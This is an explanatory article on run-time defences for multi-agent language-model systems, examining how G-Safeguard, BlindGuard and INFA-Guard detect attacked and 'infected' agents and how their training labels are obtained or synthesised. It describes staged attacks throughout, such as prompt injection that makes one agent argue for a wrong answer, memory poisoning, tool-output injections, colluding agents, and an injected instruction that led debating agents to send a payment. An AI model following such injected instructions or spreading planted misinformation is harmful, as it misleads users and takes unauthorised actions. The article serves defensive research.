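# Labelled and synthesised attack data in run-time defences for AI agents

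## What is a run-time defence for AI agents, and what does it need labels for?

A run-time defence inspects AI agents while they work and intervenes when it finds something suspicious. An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, memory and messages to complete a task. It may search the web, read a file, send an email or write to another agent. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) treats the language model as the core that reasons and decides, and tools, memory and the environment as additions that extend its abilities. Each addition also gives attackers another way to compromise the agent.

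Many run-time defences contain a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes by training on examples already marked with the right answer, called a label. An agent's label might be "attack agent", "infected" or "normal".

Run-time guardrails are one of several ways to protect agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also lists architectures that isolate components from the start, safeguards for coordination between agents, and operational tools such as formal verification and incident response. Run-time monitors cause delay, and attackers can evade them. Their main appeal is that they sit in the agent's execution loop, the cycle in which it reads, decides and acts, so developers can add them to an existing system without changing the underlying model. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) makes this point, but also warns that nobody can list in advance all the ways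 an agent may fail, and that attackers adapt to the defences they meet. A collection of labelled attacks therefore covers only the attacks that somebody has already thought of or seen.

### Five agents and one question

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages while working on a shared task. Researchers draw it as a graph, with the agents as nodes and the message channels as edges.

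Suppose five agents discuss a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. An adversary controls agent 1's instructions and has told it to argue for C. After the first round of messages, the other four still answer B. Agent 2 switches to C in round two, and agent 3 does the same in round three. Agents 4 and 5 stay with B, but a majority vote now returns C. Agent 1 is an attack agent because the adversary controls it directly. Agents 2 and 3 are infected because the messages they received led them to the wrong answer, though nobody tampered with them.

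This case is invented, but it follows experiments in *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence for multi-agent systems that several later studies use as their starting point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues connected agents in chains, trees, stars and random graphs, gave them questions from CSQA (a test of commonsense knowledge) and MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), and instructed some agents to persuade the others of a supplied answer. Without a defence, the share of wrong answers on CSQA rose from 29% in the opening round to 46% after three rounds of messages when all the agents used GPT-4o-mini and were connected in a chain. With DeepSeek-V3 in a star, it rose from 25% to 74%.

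The multi-agent studies stage three types of attack:

- In prompt injection, the adversary places text in the instructions or inputs that an agent reads. Agent 1 is an example.
- In memory poisoning, the adversary puts false records or documents into the store that an agent consults, and the agent then passes on conclusions drawn from them.
- In a tool attack, the adversary exploits an agent's external tools, for instance by hiding an instruction in the result that a tool returns.

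*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reuse these attack types and most of the same datasets. *SAIGuard* (2026) uses a similar set-up, by default with eight agents and three attack instances. The shared design makes the defences easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from one family of staged attacks.

### Detection and remediation

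A run-time defence has two parts, detection and remediation. Detection identifies the agents, messages or actions that look suspicious, and remediation is what the defence then does about them.

In the G-Safeguard experiments, the defence checks for attacked agents at the end of each round. An existing language tool converts the agents' messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A graph neural network, a model that combines each node's data with its neighbours' data, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The defence deletes the outgoing channels of the agents it flags.

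How much the defence helps depends on when it flags agent 1. If it does so after round one, agent 1's arguments for C no longer reach agents 2 and 3. If it does so only after round three, two other agents are already repeating the wrong answer, and cutting off agent 1 does not stop them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard cannot stop the initial compromise and mainly limits further spread.

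The same detector can trigger different remedies. Miao and colleagues isolate a flagged agent by cutting its incoming and outgoing links, while Zhou and colleagues replace attack agents and rewrite the replies of infected agents.

### Three uses of labels

Labels can be used to fit a detector, choose the score above which it raises an alarm, and measure how well it works. Discussions of "label-free" defences often concern only the fitting.

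A supervised detector learns from both attacked and normal examples, with labels. Wang and colleagues fit theirs with a standard formula called cross-entropy loss. Let y be 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for a normal one, and let p be the detector's estimate of the probability of attack. The loss for that agent is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For an attacked agent, the loss is about 0.11 if the detector gives a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the average loss over many agents and rounds. This method cannot start without labels because the loss cannot be computed without a value for y.

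An unsupervised detector trains without attack labels, usually on normal behaviour only, and its score reflects how far an agent departs from that behaviour. Miao and colleagues, for example, trained BlindGuard on conversations that nobody had attacked. In an older scheme, set out in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), training on normal examples alone counts as "semisupervised", and "unsupervised" means having no prior knowledge of the data. "Normal" is a label too, because somebody has to vouch that the training records contain no attacks.

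Once a detector produces scores, the defence needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. Suppose that after round one, agents 1 to 5 receive scores of 0.62, 0.35, 0.20, 0.41 and 0.15, in that order. A threshold of 0.5 isolates only agent 1. At 0.4 the defence also isolates agent 4, which had the right answer, and at 0.7 it isolates no agents.

One common way to choose the threshold is to try several values on a labelled validation set (examples kept out of training) and keep the best. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out that this requires labelled data, which are already scarce in this setting. *DQS* (2025), also on time series, states that many publications on unsupervised detection set their thresholds with labelled data, which technically makes their methods supervised.

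Developers can set a detector's threshold without labels. *K^4* (2025), a study of anomalies in computer logs, calls tuning on held-out labels "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments". Its simple alternative is to flag anything that scores above a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th. If the training data are normal and resemble normal cases in deployment, the 95th percentile should produce false alarms on roughly 5% of normal cases, but it doesn't show how many attacks the detector will catch. Another option is to flag a fixed share of cases, which requires a rough idea of how common attacks are.

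BlindGuard's main experiments rely on this kind of knowledge. The defence flags the three highest-scoring agents, and every test system contains exactly three compromised agents. An operator would rarely know that number, so Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold of 0.5 in eight combinations of attack and graph. In three of them, the share of wrong answers after three rounds was five to six percentage points higher than when the defence flagged three agents. In the other five, it was the same or about a point lower. The threshold version still did much better than no defence, so the method does not depend entirely on knowing the number of compromised agents.

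Labels are hardest to avoid when measuring performance. To check whether a flag was correct, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning labels that are taken as correct. In *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, Idan (2024) notes that validation usually requires a labelled set, which nobody can build while the data remain unlabelled. Idan proposes a way to validate without one, but the studies of multi-agent defences rely on labels. A defence fitted without labels can therefore still need them for choosing the threshold and for evaluation. The evaluation also needs separate examples, because a threshold tends to look good on the cases used to choose it.

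### What the measures count

The multi-agent studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of agents giving wrong or malicious output. ASR@3 is the ASR after three rounds of messages. In the five-agent case, three of five agents answer C after round three, so ASR@3 is 60%. Without the attack agent, it is two of four, or 50%, so comparisons between studies should account for which agents are counted. ASR also includes ordinary mistakes, because any incorrect answer counts.

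ASR measures the outcome of the whole defence, whereas AUC measures only the detector. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. With the scores above, agent 1 ranks above all four normal agents, so AUC is 100%. If agent 4 had scored 0.70, agent 1 would rank above only three of the four, and AUC would be 75%. AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with an AUC of 100% still detects no attacks if its operator sets the threshold too high.

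A defence's AUC does not always predict its ASR. When Miao and colleagues tested prompt injection on MMLU questions with the agents in a chain, the supervised G-Safeguard reached an AUC of 99% and BlindGuard 86%, yet ASR@3 was 19.33% with either defence. In another test, they ran the agents on a weaker language model, Qwen3-8B. AUC stayed similar but ASR rose, which they attribute partly to the weaker model being more likely to follow adversarial prompts.

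Three further measures describe a detector after somebody has fixed its threshold. Take 100 agents, of which 10 are attack agents and 90 are normal, and a detector that produces the following result:

| | Attack agents | Normal agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks (8 of 17, or about 47%). Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, 9 of the 17 agents that this defence would cut off or replace are doing nothing wrong. If attacks were rarer, precision would be lower at the same recall and false-positive rate.

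Every cell in the table depends on knowing which agents were attack agents.

### Where the labels come from

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the instructions for agent 1 and can label it as an attacker before the discussion begins. The answer key then shows which of the other agents moved from the right answer to the wrong one. Wang and colleagues built their prompt-injection data from 800 sampled combinations of questions and graphs, and nobody had to inspect the conversations to find the attackers.

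Now suppose the same discussion appears in the logs of a deployed system, with three agents answering C and two answering B. There may be no answer key, since the operator presumably asked the question to learn the answer. Agent 1 may have received malicious instructions, or it may have made a mistake that two other agents copied. Mistakes are common enough to make this ambiguity a serious problem. In Wang and colleagues' CSQA experiments, 19% to 34% of answers were already wrong in the opening round, depending on the model and the graph, and many of these were probably ordinary errors.

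Well-annotated examples of real attacks are also hard to obtain because, according to Miao and colleagues, the attacks are sparse and camouflaged. The problem is familiar from older work on anomaly detection. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) explains that building ground truth takes expert judgement, and that because anomalies are rare, experts need very large datasets to label enough of them.

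INFA-Guard is a supervised defence that uses labels for both attack and infected agents. Zhou and colleagues list its reliance on synthesised training data and ground-truth annotations as a limitation, because it could become a bottleneck in "label-scarce domains". They suggest that later versions might reduce this reliance by training on pseudo-labels, which a model assigns to unlabelled data.

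## What do attack and infection labels add to a defence?

In the five-agent case, agent 1 attacks and agents 2 and 3 pass on its answer. Anyone who trains a detector on such discussions has to decide whether to class agents 2 and 3 with agent 1, with the honest agents 4 and 5, or separately. G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues released in February 2025 and presented that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, learns from a single label, for attack agents. INFA-Guard, which Zhou and colleagues released in January 2026, adds a label for infection. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, G-Safeguard removed most of the damage from attacks and INFA-Guard removed part of what was left. It is less clear that the infection label caused INFA-Guard's further improvement, and the label also has some awkward properties.

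### How G-Safeguard turns messages into a decision

Suppose the five agents form a chain, 1–2–3–4–5, and each exchanges messages with its immediate neighbours. At the end of a round, G-Safeguard converts each agent's latest and earlier replies into one embedding. It also builds an embedding for each channel from the messages that one agent has sent to the other. The function that merges those messages ignores their order, so the embedding for the channel from agent 1 to agent 2 reflects what agent 1 said but not when.

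The embeddings then go into a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours. In a toy version with one number per agent, agent 1 starts at 1 because it argues for C, and the other four start at 0. Each agent's new value is half its old value plus half the average of its neighbours' old values. After one update, agent 2 has 0.25 and agent 3 still has 0. After a second, agent 3 has about 0.06, although it has never exchanged a message with agent 1. Each update, or layer, lets information travel one step further along the graph. G-Safeguard's network does the same with long lists of numbers, includes the channel embeddings in every update, and learns from training data how much weight to give each input.

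After the last layer, a scoring function reduces each agent's numbers to a single score s. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns s into a probability of attack.

The calculation up to this point uses no labels. Training introduces them through the cross-entropy loss, which Wang and colleagues average over all agents and all rounds. The derivative of that loss with respect to the score s is p − y, where y is the label (1 for an attack agent, 0 for any other), so the label determines whether training raises or lowers the score. Suppose the detector gives agent 2 a probability of 0.7 in round three, when agent 2 is already arguing for C. If the developer has labelled agent 2 as 0, the derivative is 0.7 and training lowers the score. With the label 1, the derivative for the same messages is −0.3 and training raises the score.

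Once trained, the detector runs without further labels. G-Safeguard cuts only a flagged agent's outgoing channels, so that agent can still receive messages. Wang and colleagues mention that an operator could instead filter the agent's output or alert a user.

In its developers' own tests, G-Safeguard greatly reduced errors on CSQA. After three rounds, the share of wrong answers was 27.5% with G-Safeguard and 46% without it for GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, and 29% and 74% for DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star. The rates with G-Safeguard were close to those in the opening round. But when agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) ended higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four types of graph, for example 29% against 21% in a chain.

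### What the attack label leaves out

Wang and colleagues say that the set of attacked agents grows from round to round as misleading messages spread. However, the label in their loss is not indexed by round, and Zhou and colleagues read G-Safeguard as detecting only the original attackers. On that reading, agent 1 has the label 1 and the other four agents have the label 0 in every round.

Three rounds with five agents give 15 training examples. Three come from agent 1, and the other 12 are labelled 0. Three of those 12 come from agents that have already adopted the attacker's answer (agent 2 in rounds two and three, and agent 3 in round three). A detector trained on these labels learns to give such agents low scores. That makes sense for finding the source of the attack, but it is less helpful for stopping the wrong answer from spreading, because agent 2 keeps its outgoing channels and can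 continue to persuade agent 3.

Zhou and colleagues treat infection as a separate class partly for this reason. They add that an infected agent can help locate the attacker, since the infection presumably came from one of the agent's neighbours.

### How INFA-Guard defines and detects infection

INFA-Guard's definition relies on a function J that checks an agent's reply. J returns 0 if the attack has succeeded on that reply and 1 if it has not. For a multiple-choice question this amounts to wrong and right. Writing R(i, k) for agent i's reply in round k, the set of infected agents in round k is

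I(k) = {agents i that are not attack agents, with J(R(i, 0)) = 1 and J(R(i, k)) = 0}.

An infected agent is thus one that the adversary does not control, that was right in the opening round, and that is wrong now. Applied to the five-agent case, the definition gives these labels:

| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, attack | C, attack | C, attack | C, attack |
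| 2 | B, normal | B, normal | C, infected | C, infected |
| 3 | B, normal | B, normal | B, normal | C, infected |
| 4 | B, normal | B, normal | B, normal | B, normal |
| 5 | B, normal | B, normal | B, normal | B, normal |

The infection label, unlike the attack label, can change between rounds. If agent 2 returned to B in a fourth round, it would be labelled normal again.

A detector that looks only at the latest replies would have trouble telling agent 1 from agent 2 in round two, because both argue for C. INFA-Guard therefore describes each agent with three embeddings: its latest reply, the difference between its latest reply and the one before, and the average of all its replies so far. (In round one there is no earlier reply to compare, so the latest reply fills all three places.)

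For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with arguments for B at (0.9, 0.1) and arguments for C at (0.2, 0.8). Agent 1 argues for C in both of the first two rounds, so its latest reply is (0.2, 0.8), its change is (0, 0) and its average is (0.2, 0.8). Agent 2 switches from B to C, so it has the same latest reply, but its change is (−0.7, 0.7) and its average is (0.55, 0.45). If agent 2 stays with C in round three, its change is also (0, 0), and only its average still shows that it argued for B earlier.

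These features show that an agent has changed its answer, but not whether the change was right. An agent that corrects a wrong answer also produces a large change. The detector does not have the correct answers at run time, so it has to tell good changes from bad ones by other signs, such as the wording of the messages and whether the agent moved towards a suspicious neighbour.

The features pass through a graph neural network with one layer shared by all rounds, followed by branches for earlier and later stages of the discussion. Later branches have more layers, up to three. Each branch ends in two small networks, called output heads, that make separate predictions from the same numbers. One gives the probability that the agent is an attack agent, P_atk, and the other the probability that it is infected, P_inf.

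### The three-part loss

Zhou and colleagues train the detector with the loss

L = L_atk + L_inf + 0.1 × L_topo.

L_atk and L_inf are cross-entropy losses of the kind G-Safeguard uses, one for each head. Suppose agent 2 in round two has a P_atk of 0.3 and a P_inf of 0.6. Its attack label is 0, so L_atk is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. Its infection label is 1, so L_inf is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Training reduces these losses by lowering the agent's P_atk and raising its P_inf.

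L_topo penalises infections that appear in isolation. For each agent it is

P_inf × (1 − highest P_atk among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P_inf among neighbours)².

Suppose the detector wrongly gives agent 5, at the end of the chain, a P_inf of 0.6. Its only neighbour, agent 4, scores 0.1 on both heads, so the penalty is 0.6 × 0.9² × 0.9², or about 0.39. Agent 2 also has a P_inf of 0.6, but its neighbours are agent 1, with a P_atk of 0.9, and agent 3, with a P_inf of 0.2. If these are the highest neighbour scores on the two heads, agent 2's penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² × 0.8², or about 0.004. The topology penalty is multiplied by 0.1 before it is added to the loss, so agent 5's adds about 0.04, while the ordinary infection term, which uses the labels, adds 0.92.

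L_topo uses no labels. It encodes an assumption about how infection spreads, which training can satisfy by lowering the isolated agent's infection score or by raising a neighbour's scores. The attack and infection labels discourage the second when the neighbour is benign. L_topo also adds little in dense graphs. If every agent has a channel to agent 1 and the detector is confident that agent 1 is compromised, the penalty is close to zero for every other agent.

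### What INFA-Guard does with its two classes

The two defences differ in remediation as well as detection. INFA-Guard replaces a flagged attack agent with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. The copy has the same language model, role, memory and tools as the original, and the graph keeps its shape. Flagged infected agents stay in place, but a separate language model, the guard model, rewrites their replies.

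Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the guard model, including in tests where the agents ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt describes it as a security filter and contains instructions to remove malicious, misleading or illogical content and to "Give the correct answer", taking the other agents' responses into account. G-Safeguard calls no guard model, whereas INFA-Guard's calls add about 7% to the tokens that the agents read and 9% to the tokens that they write, a small overhead for a defence of this kind.

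### The results

Zhou and colleagues tested both defences on random graphs. The table gives ASR@3 in per cent for systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The first three tests use prompt injection. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
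| CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tool attacks | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Memory attacks | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

A simple average over the ten tests falls from 43% without a defence to 16% with G-Safeguard and 10% with INFA-Guard. G-Safeguard, which combines a detector trained only on attack labels with a crude remedy, therefore accounts for 27 points of the reduction, and INFA-Guard as a whole accounts for another six. INFA-Guard's advantage is largest on CSQA with Qwen3-235B (12.9 points) and disappears on GSM8K, where G-Safeguard leaves little to improve. One of the several training-free defences in the comparison does better than INFA-Guard on tool attacks with Qwen3-235B.

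The tests probably used only about 60 questions each. Zhou and colleagues report how often the majority of agents reached the right result, and most of those figures are whole multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that size. If so, the majority of GPT-4o-mini agents got 46 CSQA questions right with INFA-Guard and 41 with G-Safeguard, a difference that could easily be luck. On memory attacks the counts would be 58 and 50, which is less likely to be luck. ASR has more data points because it is measured per agent, but agents that discuss the same question do not make independent mistakes.

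The size of the gain also depends on how the experimenters set up the attack. In the random-graph tests that Wang and colleagues ran with GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks had an ASR of 26% without a defence and 3.3% with G-Safeguard. The later comparison used a version that succeeded much more often, with an ASR of 67.5% without a defence and 13.1% with G-Safeguard. The original 3.3% would have left INFA-Guard hardly any room to do better.

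### Do the infection labels cause the gain?

The most direct support comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues used attack agents for a single round to start the spread of errors. They compared no defence, a defence against attack agents only, and a defence against both attack and infected agents. When the infected agents remained, ASR@3 was 11% higher on memory attacks and 30% higher on tool attacks than when the defence handled both groups.

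Infected agents clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't separate an infected agent's own wrong answer from the wrong answers it causes in others. An infected agent that nobody corrects counts as wrong in the final tally whether or not it persuades anyone else. If agent 2 has switched to C and the defence removes only agent 1, one of the four remaining agents is wrong. If agent 2 then convinces agent 3, two of the four are wrong. Repairing agent 2's reply prevents both errors. Zhou and colleagues also observed increases of 5% on tool attacks and 7% on memory attacks between the first and third rounds, which is better evidence that the infection continues to develop.

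Removing any one part of INFA-Guard made the defence worse. This was true of infection-aware detection, so the labels probably contribute. Removing the remediation strategy did the most harm, raising ASR@3 to 12.9%. INFA-Guard differs from G-Safeguard in both detection and remediation, so its lead cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

The rewriting prompt is a reason for caution, because a guard model that supplies correct answers will lower ASR even when the errors it fixes have nothing to do with an attack. This seems to have happened with GPT-4o-mini on CSQA. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied debates between language models without any attackers. It found that a single GPT-4o-mini answered 74.8% of CSQA questions correctly, so about 25% of its answers were wrong. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same model was wrong 29% of the time in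 the opening round, and INFA-Guard finished at 23.3%. A defence that only undid the attack should finish near the model's ordinary error rate, but this one finished slightly below it, with help from a stronger model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different question samples.

The Qwen3-235B results suggest that the guard model did more than substitute its own answers. INFA-Guard brought those agents down to 13.4% on CSQA, while GPT-4o got about 20% of opening answers wrong in the random-graph tests by Wang and colleagues. Substitution alone should have given a result nearer to 20%. However, the guard model could also draw on the honest agents' replies, many of which were presumably right. The guard model's better knowledge may explain only part of the gain with the weaker agents.

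If the infection labels helped mainly by stopping infected agents from persuading others, INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard should widen as the discussion goes on. With GPT-4o-mini on CSQA, the lead grew only from 7.4 points after round one to 8.4 after round three. On memory attacks it grew from 11.2 to 11.9. Most of the lead was present after round one, which is consistent with INFA-Guard rewriting replies in the round where it flags them, while G-Safeguard's cuts affect only the next round. Tool attacks fit the prediction much better, with the lead growing from 3.1 to 11 points as ASR rose with G-Safeguard and fell with INFA-Guard.

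A cleaner test would use the same remediation for both defences. For example, G-Safeguard could replace the agents it detects as attackers, and the same guard model could rewrite as many replies as INFA-Guard does, but from other agents chosen at random. If INFA-Guard still did better, the difference would come from knowing which agents were infected. The current evidence that infection labels help is reasonable for tool attacks and rather weak for questions with right and wrong answers.

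### Problems with the infection label

The definition requires a person or a system to decide whether each reply is right. Replies to multiple-choice questions are checked against an answer key. For memory attacks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether an agent's answer meant the same as the reference answer, so one model's judgement serves as the ground truth. Tool attacks need no answer key, because the experimenter knows which malicious instruction the tool returned and can check whether an agent followed it.

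A list of permitted actions can also substitute for an answer key. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debating agents, specifies which files and tools the agents may use for each task. In one case, the agents had to update an address, and an injected instruction led them to a file containing a payment request. Two of the five agents recommended the payment at first. After one round of debate all five did, and the system sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the file but did not pay. A labeller could mark the three agents that changed their recommendations as infected by comparing those recommendations with the authorised actions. This method can identify forbidden actions, but not a bad summary or a wrong diagnosis.

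Correctness is also a rough measure of influence. In another case from *MADBench*, three colluding agents pushed a wrong film title. The two honest agents started with the right title but changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". The attack affected them, though they never adopted the attackers' answer. A judge that could only label answers right or wrong would have to group them with agents that did adopt it, or else count their non-answers as right.

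#### Honest mistakes that count as infection

The definition of infection does not require an attacker to have caused the error. An agent that starts with the right answer and later reasons its way to a wrong one is labelled infected, and so is one persuaded by another agent that is honest but mistaken.

Wynn and colleagues ran two-round debates among three honest agents and found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. Promising them a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce these switches. The harm was greatest in weaker groups. When one Llama-3.1-8B agent debated with two Mistral-7B agents on MMLU, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 40% to 28%. With three GPT-4o-mini agents on CSQA, it fell only from 75.6% to 74.8%.

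Two other studies suggest that correct agents are more likely to be swayed when the agents disagree at the start. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, debated each problem. When all three began with the right verdict, the final verdict was also right, but when they began by disagreeing, incorrect reasoning from peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents that begin in a correct majority are still correct at the end more than 97% of the time. False infection labels should therefore be concentrated in the harder questions, where honest agents disagree from the start.

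How much this matters depends on how common real infections are relative to false ones, and the studies report very different rates of real infection. Liu and colleagues placed up to three compromised agents among five, all on GPT-4o, and found that at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In the random-graph CSQA tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of wrong answers from GPT-4o agents rose from 20% to 44% over three rounds, which implies that at least 30% of the initially right agents switched. The two studies used different questions and forms of debate, and the *MADBench* agents could look up evidence, which may have made them harder to persuade.

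If 2% of initially right agents would have switched without any attack, then about one infection label in 15 is false when 30% switch in the attacked discussions, and most are false when only 3.3% switch. Infections may become rarer as models improve. With three colluding agents, the attack turned a right final answer into a wrong one on 28% of tasks with GPT-4o, 7% with GPT-5 and 3% with GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. A developer who staged the same attacks on newer models would collect fewer true examples of infection, but might label just as many ordinary mistakes as infections.

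#### Agents that were wrong from the start

An agent that gives the wrong answer in round 0 can never be labelled infected, because the definition requires its answer in that round to be right. If agent 4 in the five-agent case chose C by mistake in round 0, it would argue for the same answer as the attacker and might persuade agents 3 and 5. Its label would still be "normal" in every round.

More than a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's opening answers on CSQA are wrong, so there will be many agents that start with the attacker's answer and argue for it. They are not attackers, and a defence has no security reason to punish them. But their text is labelled "normal", while very similar text from other agents is labelled "infected". The main difference is whether the agent has changed its answer, so a detector trained on these labels may partly learn to detect that change.

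The label also misses some successful attacks. If agent 4 was about to correct its mistake and the attacker's arguments convinced it to stay with C, the attack has done damage that the definition does not count.

#### The neighbour proof

Zhou and colleagues support their topology term with a proof that every infected agent has a neighbour that is either infected or an attack agent, and that a path of infected agents leads back to an attacker. They argue that an agent could not have become infected if all its neighbours were benign. Repeating this step from neighbour to neighbour eventually leads to an attack agent.

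This holds if "infected" means "misled by an attack", but it does not follow from the paper's definition, which counts an agent as infected when it goes from right to wrong for any reason. The attack-free debates of Wynn and colleagues are a counterexample, because agents went from right to wrong in systems with no attack agent for a path to lead to. The proof also needs to assume that agents never lose a right answer spontaneously and that honest agents never mislead each other.

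Zhou and colleagues also make the weaker claim that an agent with a compromised neighbour is at least as likely to be infected as an agent picked without regard to its neighbours. This holds whenever compromised neighbours raise the risk, even if some agents go wrong by themselves, because the overall infection rate is a weighted average of the rates among agents with and without a compromised neighbour. The claim is a sensible basis for a soft penalty in training, but it does not justify treating a lone infected agent as proof that a neighbour is compromised.

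INFA-Guard comes close to doing so in a correction step that runs after the detector. The step keeps a smoothed infection score for each agent, combining 30% of the new prediction with 70% of the previous smoothed score. If the score of an apparently normal agent rises by 0.05 or more, the step tries to find a source by selecting the agent's neighbour with the highest attack or infection probability and assigning it to the matching class.

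Suppose agent 5 changes its answer for a legitimate reason, and its infection prediction jumps to 0.4 from a smoothed score of 0.1. The new smoothed score is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, a rise of 0.09. Agent 4 is the only neighbour, so the defence flags agent 4. The rule compares neighbours with each other and sets no minimum score, so agent 4 can have low probabilities on both heads and still end up in a suspect class. If that class is "infected", GPT-4o rewrites a good reply. If it is "attack", agent 4 loses its role, memory and tools and becomes a copy of another agent. This does little harm on a benchmark where all the agents answer the same question, but it could stop the work in a system where only agent 4 had access to the accounts.

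#### Comparing with an unattacked run

Liu and colleagues assign blame differently, by pairing every attacked run with a clean run that uses the same task, model settings, random seed and number of rounds. They leave out tasks on which the clean run's final answer is wrong, because an error there cannot be attributed to the attack.

They apply this comparison between the attacked and clean runs to the system's final answer, but it would also work for individual agents. An agent would count as infected in round three if its answer in that round was wrong in the attacked run and right in the clean run. Agent 5 would keep the label "normal" if it reasoned its way to the wrong answer in both runs. Agent 4 would be labelled infected if it started out wrong and corrected itself only in the clean run, whereas the present definition rules out that label.

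Pairing roughly doubles the computation needed for the simulation and still requires an answer key. It also leaves some noise, since language models can give different replies to the same prompt and one clean run shows only one way the discussion might have gone. Several clean runs would give an estimate of how often each agent goes wrong without an attack. The operator of a deployed system can make this comparison only by replaying the task without the attacker's input, which requires knowing what that input was.

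## How is labelled attack data synthesised?

Labelling recorded attacks by hand takes a long time. Suppose a developer has records of 800 discussions, each with eight agents and three rounds of messages, and wants to label whether an adversary controlled each agent in each round. That requires 800 × 8 × 3 = 19,200 labels. At one minute per label, a reviewer would need 320 hours, or eight working weeks. If control never changes during a discussion, the reviewer would need only one label per agent, or 6,400 in total, but would still have to read every message and could still mistake an honest error for an attack. A developer who stages the discussions and chooses the attackers knows every label before the first message, so nobody has to label the records by hand.

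Running the simulation costs little. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, estimate that writing one labelled example with GPT-5 cost less than $0.02 at September 2025 prices. At that rate, the roughly 20,000 examples they generated for training would cost less than $400. Open models would have cost roughly a tenth as much.

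Staging also lets developers choose the proportion of attacks, which Huang and colleagues found to matter more than the amount of data. Changing the mix from three harmless examples per harmful one to four harmful examples per harmless one raised the share of harmful cases their detector caught by 15 to 20 percentage points. Growing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only two to five points. An operator's logs are unlikely to contain four attacks for each normal task. However, a detector trained on such a mix leans towards predicting attacks, which probably suits their test set, where 40% of cases are risky, better than a deployed system, where hardly any are.

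### Staging attacks between agents

To create attack data for G-Safeguard, Wang and colleagues sampled questions from the benchmarks CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K and generated communication graphs at five densities. At a density of 0.2, a fifth of the possible channels between agents exist, and at 1 every agent has a channel to every other. They combined questions with graphs, drew 800 combinations at random, and told some agents in each to spread misinformation. Then they let the agents talk and saved the messages.

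The other two attack types need small changes. For memory attacks, Wang and colleagues planted the misinformation in an agent's memory. For tool attacks, they used InjecAgent, a public collection of cases in which a tool's output contains a malicious instruction, and kept only the cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini. Presumably they wanted agents to resist the instruction on their own, so that they could attribute later failures to the influence of other agents. This selection makes the spread of an attack easier to see, but excludes tool attacks that work on GPT-4o-mini directly.

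Only the attackers follow a script in these runs. Language models generate the other agents' responses, and nobody decides in advance whether agent 2 will give in to the attack. The failures are therefore genuine, but the developer has to work out afterwards which agents to label as infected.

Working them out under Zhou and colleagues' definition for INFA-Guard means judging every reply by an honest agent, including those in the opening round. If all eight agents' replies are counted, 800 discussions of the size above would need 25,600 judgements. Replies to multiple-choice questions are checked against an answer key. For memory attacks, the GPT-4o-mini judge must return 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and cannot mark a reply as unclear. In half of the experiments, the agents being judged also ran on GPT-4o-mini. Using the same model for both is less of a concern because the judge has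 the reference answer and doesn't need to know the subject. It is more likely to make mistakes on partial answers and unusual wording.

It is hard to tell how many staged runs a developer needs for infection labels. Zhou and colleagues give the learning rate and the weight of the topology penalty they used to train INFA-Guard, but not the number of labelled runs.

### Writing a risk into a harmless plan

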